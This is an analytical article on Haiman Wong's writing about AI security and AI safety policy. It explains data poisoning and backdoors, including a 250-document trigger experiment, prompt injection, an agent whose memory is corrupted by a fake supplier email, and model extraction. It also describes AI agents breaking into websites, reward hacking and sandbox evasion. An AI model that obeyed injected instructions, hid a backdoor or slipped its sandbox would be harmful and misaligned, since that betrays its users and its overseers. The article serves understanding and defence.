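# Haiman Wong on securing AI systems and on AI security versus AI safety

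## Haiman Wong's work and the dispute over "safety" and "security"

Haiman Wong is a cybersecurity policy researcher who wrote about artificial intelligence for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, from November 2023 until some time in 2026. Most of her work there concerns AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and their components from deliberate attack, theft and tampering. A related field, AI safety, aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker. Policy writers often used the two words in the same phrase. During 2025 the British and American governments took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes, and the choice of word came to signal how far someone wanted the state to regulate AI. Wong thinks US policy should start from concrete security problems and rely on voluntary federal guidance.

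### From bank security to AI policy

Wong worked in security operations before moving into policy. Her March 2026 CV lists her first post in the field as cyber risk analyst at Conquest Cyber, from July 2020 to February 2021. She then spent almost two years at the bank Northern Trust, starting in cyber threat intelligence (tracking who might attack an organisation and how), where she prepared more than 150 briefings. In October 2022 she moved to data science and used natural language processing (software that analyses text) on more than 1.5 million security logs to help the bank respond to incidents.

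She has also worked with American University's Internet Governance Lab since April 2022, and co-wrote a study there of 75,590 disputes over domain names. She helped lead a tutorial for the lab on analysing public comments, using the responses that shaped a federal framework for managing AI risk. She was studying for a doctorate in technology at Purdue University while at R Street.

The R Street Institute started a working group on AI and cybersecurity shortly before Wong arrived, and AIwire carried the announcement in October 2023 (AIwire, 2023). The institute planned six months of work and named fifteen members and advisers, including Google and Palo Alto Networks staff, academics, a retired general and several congressional aides. Wong was not on that first list, but according to her CV she later co-led the group, which ran for nine months.

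The R Street Institute's biography page, *Haiman Wong*, now lists her as a former resident fellow. Her CV still listed the post as current in March 2026, so she left after that. Web and news searches show no new post or publications since.

Her employer's outlook matters for interpreting her work. R Street Institute (2025) describes itself as "promoting free markets and limited, effective government". Its cybersecurity team, to which Wong belonged, wants to protect personal information "while discouraging government overreach" (R Street Institute, *Cybersecurity*). But the team's most prominent cause is a national data security and privacy statute that would put legal duties on companies, so it does not oppose binding law as such. The institute also says in its *2024 Impact Report* that it accepts compromises that fall short of the best solution. R Street is therefore likely to start from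 a presumption against regulation but still accept some of it.

### Her main texts

The table lists the main texts in order. The dates and bylines follow Wong's CV and the R Street Institute's listings, chiefly *AI Security* and *Cyber Threats*.

| Date | Text | Credited to | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Working-group articles, including *Harnessing AI's Potential* | R Street and its working group | AI's uses in cyber defence, the risks to AI systems, and governance |
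| July 2024 | *Securing the Future of AI at the Edge* | R Street, with Wong as contact | Protecting AI that runs on phones and laptops |
| September 2024 | *US May Be Losing the Race for Global AI Leadership*, in Dark Reading | Wong | Opinion article on American competitiveness |
| January 2025 | *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities* | Wong and Brandon Pugh | An agenda for the new administration and Congress |
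| February 2025 | *DeepSeek's cybersecurity failures expose a bigger risk* | Wong | Lessons from security lapses at a Chinese AI developer |
| March 2025 | Comments on the federal AI Action Plan | Wong and Pugh, for R Street's cybersecurity team | Advice to the Trump administration |
| Spring 2025 | *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* | Wong | Security implications of models that anyone can download |
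| May 2025 | Comments on the federal AI research plan | Wong, for R Street | Research on open-source AI, standards and metrics |
| May 2025 | *The Rise of AI Agents* | Wong, with Tiffany Saade | Security of AI systems that act over many steps |
| July 2025 | *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* | Wong | Analysis of the finished plan |
| July 2025 | *Open-Source AI in America* | Wong | A policy roadmap for open models |
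| February 2026 | *I've Been Scammed, Now What?*, in American Affairs | Wong | Fraud against ordinary Americans |

Some of these views are not Wong's alone. The working-group articles grew out of the group's discussions and use "we" throughout, so their views belong to R Street and the group. Brandon Pugh, who signed two of the 2025 texts with her, directed the cybersecurity team. Tiffany Saade was a Stanford graduate student when she contributed to the agents paper, according to R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks*.

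The working group started with AI's potential benefits. R Street Institute's *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity* includes among them cutting the analysis of a security incident from minutes to milliseconds. Wong and Pugh repeated that claim in January 2025 in a paper that also described new risks, and R Street Institute has a news account of that paper. The figure covers only the speed of analysis, not how often the analysis is right or how long a human takes to act on it.

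The July 2024 explainer is a good example of the institute's approach. Large AI models had mostly run in data centres, and manufacturers were starting to put smaller ones on "edge" devices, meaning hardware close to the user. R Street Institute's *Securing the Future of AI at the Edge* (2024) cited a forecast that shipments of AI-capable PCs and phones would reach 295 million by the end of 2024, up from 29 million in 2023. Keeping data on the device exposes less of it to interception, but the hardware is easier to physically reach and tamper with. The explainer matches threats with defences for the device, the network and the AI computing layer. It makes two modest requests of policymakers, to support products that are secure by design and to fund joint research.

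Over the following year, Wong turned from the parts of an AI system to how it is distributed and used. The agents paper with Saade covers systems that perceive, reason, remember and act, and the two open-source papers cover models whose makers cannot control copies after release. By 2025 she was also writing about scams, first with C. Melear and then alone in American Affairs. The work on scams is more about the victims of crime than about attacks on AI systems.

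### What the two words mean

In a simple security case, a spammer slips mislabelled messages into a mail filter's training data, and the filter later lets the spammer's mail through. The harm is deliberate, and the remedy is to keep the spammer away from the data or detect the tampering.

As an example of a safety problem, R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential* describes an AI trading system that manipulates the market because its designers rewarded it for short-term profit. The system does what its reward encourages rather than what its owners want, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Better passwords and cleaner data would not prevent this, because no attacker is involved and the fault is in the system's goal.

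Oddly, the article classes that example as a *security* risk. It divides threats to AI security into data, infrastructure and "unintentional exploits", the last of which includes reward hacking and models that respond badly to small changes in wording. By the definitions used here, those are safety problems unless an attacker triggers them. R Street's working group therefore divided safety from security differently than the later political argument did, and someone who adopted its list of security risks would already be working on part of AI safety.

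In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Rescorla (2026) distinguishes three possibilities more clearly. AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. Attackers can craft inputs that make a system produce the result they want. People can also use a system that works properly to do harm, such as by mounting a cyberattack. The terms are least settled for this last possibility, misuse, which some writers count as safety and governments increasingly call security.

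Some events are both safety failures and security incidents. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a task, and the agent breaks into another firm's website to get something it needs. This is a safety failure for the agent's developer, since no person ordered the break-in, and an ordinary intrusion for the website's owner. If the site stores AI models or training data, it is also an AI security incident in the strict sense. Writing in November for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) said in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the news had been full of AI breaching the security of websites. They pointed to long-standing cybersecurity practices as an answer. Those practices would protect the website whether the intruder was a person or a program, but they would do less to explain why the agent chose to break in, or to stop it from trying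 the next site.

### Who can compel whom

Wong's proposals lean on three federal bodies, and it is easy to overestimate what they can order anyone to do.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a method for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of their AI systems. Private firms do not have to use it. A federal information security statute requires federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards, and contractors can take on similar duties when they sign a government contract. NIST itself cannot punish a company that ignores its advice.

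The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, for example to repair a software flaw by a set date. It has much less power over private companies. CISA can subpoena internet providers to learn who owns a vulnerable device, and a 2022 law directs it to write rules under which infrastructure operators must report serious cyber incidents. Neither power lets it tell an AI developer how to train or test a model. Wong and Saade proposed that CISA help secure AI agents through channels for sharing information and security tools, which the agency can offer without new authority.

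The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, describes CAISI in *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI works with developers who volunteer, and can also study models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's consent. It published a report on DeepSeek in autumn 2025, and a lawmaker praised it at the hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, and NIST (2026) stated that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

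CAISI's position is also less stable than that of the other two, since it began as an executive branch initiative. The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Jay Obernolte planned a bill to formalise the centre. A White House order of June 2026 kept reviews of advanced models voluntary. Tarre (2026), in *White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny*, noted that this may leave gaps as those models move closer to critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department has coercive tools, such as export controls, but these belong to other parts of the department.

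### How the words became political in 2025

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes around that time. President Joe Biden had just signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government and gave NIST a long list of testing guidance to write. The vocabulary was still largely nonpartisan. In *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance*, R Street Institute's working group recommended support for research and standards in "AI safety and security" and said the work of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium should be "encouraged and appropriately funded".

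President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Wong and Pugh welcomed this in their March comments on the AI Action Plan, which R Street Institute's *AI Security* lists under both their names. They called the order's rules "heavy-handed" and its removal a return to an open regulatory environment. "Heavy-handed" is a strong description of an order whose main direct demand on AI developers was for information. Still, the comments do not contradict the working group's earlier advice, because someone can want NIST to develop better tests and still object to a president ordering companies to hand over their results.

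Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 did the most to set the tone. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned European governments against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulating in the name of safety, and gave the centre a mandate that included cyber, biological and chemical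 risks and the evaluation of foreign AI systems.

The renamings make "security" ambiguous. In Wong's technical writing it mostly means protecting AI systems from people, while in the British institute's new name it mostly means protecting people from what AI makes possible. The institute had studied much of the latter as safety under its old name. Two officials can therefore both endorse "AI security" while one is thinking of stolen model weights and the other of a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent.

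The older word, "safety", also remained in use in Washington. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that their letter called for more rigorous tests for security threats and for "sandbox evasion", in which a model gets around the isolated environment meant to contain it. Sandboxes are an ordinary security tool, but in this case the threat comes from the AI system itself.

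## How AI systems are attacked, in Wong's account

Wong sets out the threats to AI systems in two main texts. *Harnessing AI's Potential*, from the working group's series, sorts them by the parts of a system. R Street Institute lists Wong, Amy Chang and Brandon Pugh as its authors and dates it to 21 February 2024. Fifteen months later, *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025) sorted the threats by the stages of an AI agent's work.

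### Two maps of the threats

The R Street Institute's 2024 article covers unintentional exploits as well as attacks on data and infrastructure. It divides infrastructure into three tiers. One consists of hardware, basic software and cloud services, which face ordinary break-ins. In the model tier, attackers try to copy the model or recover the private data it learned from. In the application tier, where people use the system, attackers can also insert their own instructions.

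Wong and Saade divide an AI agent into four layers. The perception layer takes in data from users, sensors and other software. The reasoning layer uses a language model to interpret the data and choose a plan. The action layer carries out the plan through tools such as email or a payment system, and the memory layer stores context for later tasks.

| Attack | Place in the 2024 article | Place in the 2025 study |
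|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data | Perception, and memory if the agent stores the bad data |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | Not named separately | Perception |
| Model extraction | Model and application tiers | Reasoning |
| Model inversion | Model tier | Reasoning |
| Prompt injection | Application tier | Action |
| Memory tampering | Absent | Memory |

The 2025 layers describe a running agent, so some attacks fit them awkwardly. Poisoning usually happens during training, before the agent has perceived anything. Injected instructions enter through perception, but Wong and Saade list them under action, where they cause harm. That placement is more useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do than for tracing how an attacker got in.

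### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit the examples its developer supplies. Anyone who controls some of those examples can therefore influence how the model behaves. Large language models learn in two phases, and the 2024 article points out that attackers can poison either one.

In pre-training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict what comes next. An attacker publishes doctored pages where the developer's software is likely to collect them. If the pages get past the developer's filters, the model learns from them. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model a particular job. An attacker might reach this set through user feedback or a shared dataset. The set has fewer genuine examples to dilute the attacker's,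 but the developer is also more likely to look through it.

According to the R Street Institute, poisoning in pre-training is harder to repair because developers have few alternative datasets, and recovery can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost is plausible mainly for a developer who must retrain a very large model from the beginning. A company that can discard a bad fine-tuning run and return to the original model would lose far less. The article also counts direct changes to a model's parameters as poisoning, but those require access to the model itself.

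A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The attacker takes a publicly available model and trains it on examples that pair a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Other examples keep its ordinary answers normal. The attacker uploads the altered model to a sharing site, where a company downloads it, fine-tunes it and builds an agent on it. The company's tests miss the backdoor because nobody types the trigger. Wong and Saade warn that the agent can inherit the backdoor in this way and still have it when deployed. The attack works only if the company picks that model, its fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, and the trigger later reaches the agent.

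Wong does not estimate in either text how much bad data an attacker would need. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

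They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models with each setup, 72 in total.

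Poisoning with 100 documents was unreliable, but 250 documents worked reliably at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took about the same number of documents. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

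This strongly supports Wong's view that many attackers could poison a model, because almost anyone can write 250 web pages. However, the attacker still has to get those pages into a particular developer's training set, and the experiment did not test that step. Gibberish is also an easy and fairly harmless behaviour to teach. The researchers did not establish that so few documents would be enough for much larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as writing insecure code on cue. They also did not establish that the backdoor would survive all the training a commercial model goes through before release.

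### Altered inputs are a different attack

Wong and Saade use "data poisoning" too broadly. Their main example for the perception layer is an attacker who makes a vision model misread an image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. They write that such changes affect the agent's "learning process". But several of the papers they cite, including Goodfellow and colleagues' *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), are about fooling a model that has already been trained.

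NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens once the model is in use and changes only its input. For example, an attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign, even if the system's training data was perfect. The attacker finds a small change that moves the image across the boundary between the two categories, either by calculating it from the model's parameters or by trying many changes and observing the outputs.

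The distinction matters because poisoning and evasion need different defences. Against poisoning, a developer can check where data came from, filter it, look for hidden triggers and, if all that fails, retrain the model. None of this would help with the stop sign. Against evasion, developers can train the model on altered images with the correct labels, average its answers over many slightly varied copies of an image, or check the camera's reading against another source such as a map, but these measures would not remove a backdoor. A company that took Wong and Saade's label literally might spend its whole budget on cleaning data and still have a car that misreads signs.

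The mix-up is somewhat understandable, because one attack can turn into the other when an agent has a memory. If the agent misreads an altered image and saves the wrong answer, the error will influence later decisions much as poisoned data would.

Neither problem has a reliable software patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in an older primer that flaws in machine learning often cannot be fixed the way flaws in ordinary software can. It expected robustness to come mostly from the surrounding system, such as backup components and people who can step in.

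### Copying a model and recovering its data

Attackers can also target what a model contains. Wong and Saade describe two such attacks under reasoning, and both may require only the ability to ask the model questions.

In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries, records the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The copy does not include the original's parameters, and it may be poor on subjects the attacker never asked about. Wong and Saade mention that the attacker can use it to avoid the cost of developing a model or to prepare attacks on the original, since an input that fools one model often fools a similar one. Developers can limit the number of queries, give less detail in each answer, and look for suspicious patterns of use, but a patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

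In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover information about the training data. With a face recognition system, the attacker might start with a random image and keep adjusting it to raise the system's confidence that it shows a particular person. Eventually the image may resemble that person. With a language model, the attacker looks for prompts that make it repeat memorised passages, perhaps including names and phone numbers. This works best on text that appeared many times in the training data, and the attacker often cannot tell a real phone number from an invented one. Removing duplicates from the training data helps, as do training methods that limit how much a model can learn from any one record, though these methods can make the model less accurate.

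Extraction has since become a dispute between governments. The Next Web (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is technically much the same as extraction, and the two sides dispute whether the Chinese companies had any right to do it.

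Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, noted that distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. US trade secret law partly supports them because it does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. But a federal appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that collecting a mass of insurance quotes with a bot could be misappropriation even though any visitor could look up each quote.

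Security researchers have good reason to class unauthorised distillation as model theft, because the developer loses some of the value of its model. "Theft" is less convincing as a legal description, because the company doing the distilling has usually paid for the answers and the developer still has its model. Breach of contract fits better, and fraud may also apply if the company used false identities. The distinction also affects how developers defend themselves, because securing a model's parameters against theft doesn't stop a customer from distilling the model by asking it millions of questions.

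It is also unclear how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. One official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several.

### Prompt injection and an agent's memory

Prompt injection exploits the way language models take in text. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page as one run of text. It is trained to follow instructions but cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. If it follows the hidden one and has access to email, it sends the files to the stranger.

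The 2024 article distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions, from this indirect kind. Indirect injection is the greater worry with agents because they read so much text written by strangers. The agent's permissions are the main limit on the damage. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot leak files by email, even if the injection succeeds.

Wong and Saade's real-world example is "Imprompter", a 2024 academic demonstration led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They describe it as an "incident" in which attackers used deceptive prompts to obtain names, email addresses and payment details. The researchers showed that the attack could work on commercial chatbots, but not that criminals were using it.

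The most original part of the R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* is its argument about memory. Attackers can corrupt an agent's memory by editing the stored records directly or by feeding the agent false information that it then saves. Wong and Saade argue that an early corruption can persist and grow stronger, because what the agent stores shapes how it later perceives and reasons.

For example, an attacker could pose as a regular supplier and email an agent that pays a company's bills, saying that the supplier has changed banks.

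- **Perception:** The agent reads the email and extracts the new account number. Nothing marks the email as suspicious.
- **Reasoning:** An invoice from the supplier is due. The agent compares the two account numbers it has and chooses the more recent one.
- **Action:** It sends the money to the attacker, and the payment goes through without an error.
- **Memory:** It records the new account as the supplier's, along with a note that a payment there succeeded.

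The next month, the real supplier sends an invoice with its real account number. The agent checks its memory, finds that the number does not match the one it used successfully last time, and flags the genuine invoice as possible fraud. The attacker has done nothing since the first email. Each further payment to the false account adds another seemingly good precedent to the agent's memory.

Deleting the email would not solve this, because the false account number is now in the agent's own records. The company would have to find every entry that depended on it. That is much easier if the agent stores the source of each fact, and easier still if a person has to confirm any change of bank details by phone, as careful accounts departments already require. Wong and Saade argue from how agents are built and do not measure how often corruption persists in practice. Their reasoning is sound for agents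 that treat their own records as trustworthy, but some errors will surface quickly, and in this example an unpaid supplier is likely to complain.

### The supply-chain cases

Most of Wong's examples of real security problems come from the AI supply chain, meaning the outside models, software and services that developers build on. The original disclosures support her general concern, but not several of the details she gives.

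Wong and Saade report that in early 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. The study describes the finding fairly, but readers could easily confuse these models with the backdoored ones described earlier. Here the danger was in the files. Many developers saved models in Pickle, a format that can contain ordinary program code, which runs as soon as someone opens the file. A victim could therefore lose control of a computer without ever using the model. JFrog also suspected that researchers, not criminals, had uploaded at least one of the models.

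Hugging Face had already developed a safer format, Safetensors, which stores a model's parameters and no code, and it offered a service that converted old files to this format. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how an attacker could take over that service. The service had to open a file to convert it, so a malicious model could run code on the service's machine. That machine very probably also held the password-like token for the conversion bot, an official account that proposes changes to other people's models. With that token, an attacker could have offered tampered models under Hugging Face's name. The bot had made 42,657 suggestions, which owners tended to accept.

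HiddenLayer tested the method on the live service but stopped before taking the token, and it warned Hugging Face before publishing. The company had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, although it publicly raised the possibility. Wong and Saade quote the disclosure accurately but misunderstand it, writing that attackers could "impersonate a chatbot" and ask it for help with a robbery or a nuclear bomb, when the bot does not chat. The real risk was that a developer would accept a tampered model from a trusted account, which would have better illustrated their point about inherited backdoors. The new format would not have protected that developer, since a backdoor sits in the parameters and needs no program code.

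A later attack relied on imitation rather than a technical flaw. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI release, with a nearly identical description and a program that stole information from Windows computers. It was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it. Not every download led to an infection, because the victim also had to run the program, but the number suggests that many developers still trust a familiar-looking name.

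ShadowRay is the best documented of Wong's cases, and the only one of the three from 2024 in which criminals certainly did extensive harm. Ray is a free framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Researchers reported five flaws in it in late 2023, and its developer, Anyscale, fixed four. The fifth was that Ray required no login to submit jobs, so anyone who could reach its control panel over a network could run programs on the machines behind it. Anyscale said this was a design choice, because users were supposed to keep Ray inside a protected network. Many users had left it open to the internet, and many security scanners ignored the flaw because it was officially "disputed".

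Oligo Security disclosed the attacks in March 2024, after finding hundreds of compromised clusters (groups of linked machines). The earliest evidence dated from September 2023. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, gives the same dates for the campaign. Most of the clusters contained software for mining cryptocurrency or keeping remote control. The intruders had also stolen encrypted passwords. Keys to databases, payment services and cloud accounts were exposed.

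Within days, Wong wrote in R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* that the incident had allowed attackers to "corrupt AI models". The disclosure supports a weaker claim, that the intruders had enough access to tamper with models or steal them. Oligo found them mostly mining cryptocurrency, and they seem to have wanted the expensive processors more than the AI.

Wong returned to the case a year later in R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, which says that thousands of companies, "including Uber, Amazon, and OpenAI", were exposed to attackers. The news report it cites, The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*, names those three only as users of Ray and attributes that to Anyscale. Neither The Record nor Oligo said that attackers had got into any of the three.

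The 2025 study also blames the "unrestricted access" that open-source AI offers, which confuses public code with an exposed control panel. Anyone may read and copy Ray's code, but the attackers got in because the control panel had no login and was reachable from the internet. A proprietary product with the same settings would have been just as easy to enter. Free distribution played some part, because companies copied ready-made setup files that left the panel exposed. In either case, the remedy is a login and a firewall. Many users evidently had not added them by the time Oligo Security found a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used the same flaw to turn Ray clusters into a self-spreading network.

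## Should policy put security before safety?

Wong argues most directly for a security-first policy in her March 2025 comments with Brandon Pugh, which the R Street Institute (2025) sent to the White House for its AI Action Plan. Wong and Pugh put "safety" in quotation marks and write that safety concerns have "often been used to justify overly cautious or restrictive policies". They call robust security an "essential foundation" for American success in AI and credit Vice President JD Vance with drawing the distinction between security and safety in Paris.

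Wong and Pugh's audience probably influenced their wording. The Trump administration had already rejected the language of safety, and anyone who wanted its support for security work had good reason to present that work as different from safety. Wong and Pugh also write that "guardrails are necessary", so they do not oppose all precaution.

### What the argument assumes

The case rests on several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

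Wong and Pugh assume that appeals to safety have led to bad policy. The best support for this assumption is how broad the term had become. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that in President Biden's executive order, safety seemed to include everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity. Such a broad term can justify almost any rule and gives developers little idea of what to prevent. That is a good reason to define safety more narrowly, but it does not show that accidents matter less than attacks.

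They also assume that adversaries will keep misusing AI whatever limits the United States sets at home. This is true of a foreign group that runs its own model or a downloaded one, but less true of a group that uses an American service. As evidence of misuse, the R Street Institute comments quote a list of tasks for which foreign hackers had used generative AI, including translating technical papers and getting help with code. OpenAI had published that list in February 2024 to describe what a Chinese group did on its platform. It closed the group's accounts, so an American company's limits did reach that adversary. The assumption is also irrelevant to harm that involves no adversary.

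Another premise is that overly broad restrictions can weaken security. Wong and Pugh give the example of anomaly detection software, which uses machine learning to flag unusual network activity. Infrastructure operators have used it for years, and a badly drafted rule against AI in power stations might ban it. The point is sound, but it is an argument for drafting all rules carefully, including security rules.

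Finally, they want the government to prioritise "evidence-based threats", such as data breaches and adversarial attacks on AI models, over "exaggerated fears". They do not say which fears are exaggerated, so a reader could take the phrase to mean science fiction or the whole field of AI safety.

The comments, the working-group article *Harnessing AI's Potential*, and Wong's study of AI agents with Tiffany Saade all leave "safety" and "security" undefined. The nearest thing to a definition is the claim that security makes AI advances "reliable, trusted worldwide, scalable, and resistant to exploitation". Only the last item is specifically about attackers, since a system can be unreliable when nobody is attacking it. The best guide to how Wong distinguishes security from safety is therefore what she counts as a security problem.

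### How much of safety is already in her agenda

Wong, Amy Chang and Pugh used the word "safety" more favorably in February 2024. In their working-group article for the R Street Institute, they listed safety among the "shared core values" of responsible AI, alongside transparency and accountability, and asked industry to ensure "the safety and security of their products". They already contrasted exaggerated fears with genuine risks, but they did not label the exaggerated fears "safety".

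The same article lists three "unintentional exploits" among security risks. One is reward hacking, the failure in its trading-system example. Another is prompt brittleness, where a small change in wording produces a very different answer. A student asking how hackers get into companies might receive instructions for doing it. The third, metaprompt override, occurs when a model departs from instructions its developer set in advance. A translation tool might ignore the context it was told to translate for.

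All of these can happen without an attacker, but two could reasonably be listed under security. An attacker can search for wording that makes a brittle model fail, and can deliberately cause an override through prompt injection. Reward hacking fits less well because it comes from the system's own goal.

By May 2025 Wong was writing about agents, and the overlap had grown. In their R Street Institute study, she and Saade warn of "agentic drift, misalignment, and overreach". Misalignment means a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. They recommend that organisations document each agent's purpose and permissions, start it in a sandbox, expand its use in stages, and be ready to roll it back if it goes beyond its purpose. They also want tools that log an agent's actions and reasoning. They say nobody is clearly responsible for the risk of "emergent multi-agent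 behavior", which appears only when agents interact, and ask Congress to fund research on such risks.

A safety researcher would recognise most of this as work on controlling AI systems. Wong's security agenda therefore already includes a substantial part of safety, the part that contains and monitors systems that may misbehave. But it lacks work on making those systems less inclined to misbehave, and none of the study's nine recommendations concerns how developers should train a model to pursue the right goals.

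### Two ways to draw the line

Many researchers separate the fields by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, he knows that something has changed. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because she can calculate a new one. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

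The example shows why one kind of protection cannot replace the other. Lin and colleagues compare this to a building. A structurally sound house can still be burgled, and one with good locks can still have faulty wiring. They classify misaligned goals as a safety problem, and all their examples of adversaries are human, such as criminals, state-sponsored hackers and malicious insiders.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They accept that the two overlap, since an attacker who takes over a system may then use it to hurt people, but they think the fields need different methods.

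Engineers measure how badly a system performs with a number called the loss. Safety work usually tries to minimise the average loss over the situations the system is likely to meet, while security work tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. A safety engineer might reasonably tolerate a fault that appears by chance in one use out of a million, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

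This makes Wong and Pugh's preference for evidence-based threats harder to apply than it sounds. Past records are a fairly good guide to accidents, which tend to recur at stable rates, but a poorer guide to attacks, because attackers change their methods. Qi and colleagues expect security specialists to plan for the worst case instead. A government that funded work only on threats with a solid record would sometimes act late on security as well as on safety.

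Qi and colleagues mainly worry that people who merge the two fields will neglect one of them, and some of their evidence supports Wong. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a safety framework for medical devices, yet it had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never to refer to attacks on AI. Word counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that people can overlook attacks when they treat security as part of safety.

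A focus on security can also lead people to neglect safety. An invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated text is weak security because a determined person can remove it by rewording the text. A security specialist might therefore reject it, even though it is a useful safety measure in the many cases where nobody tries to remove it. The two aims can also conflict directly. Training a model on deliberately altered inputs makes it harder to fool but often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

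Wong and Pugh want the United States to promote security-based standards abroad and to counter restrictive foreign "AI safety" measures. Language is another problem for this plan. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese and Russian each use one word for both "safety" and "security", so American diplomats would have to explain the difference to their Chinese counterparts before they could argue for one over the other.

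### Doing security first

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until late 2024, offers a better argument for putting security first than Wong and Pugh do. Brundage's *Why Security Comes First* defines security as preventing the theft of AI technology or tampering with it, and safety as preventing accidents, but admits that these definitions are simplified. Independent experts thought that the leading companies were years from withstanding a determined attack by China or Russia. Rules for using a model safely do little good once it is stolen, because the thief won't follow them. Security also depends on chips, buildings and staff clearances, which take years to put in place, while Brundage expects that AI could speed up much of the research on safety.

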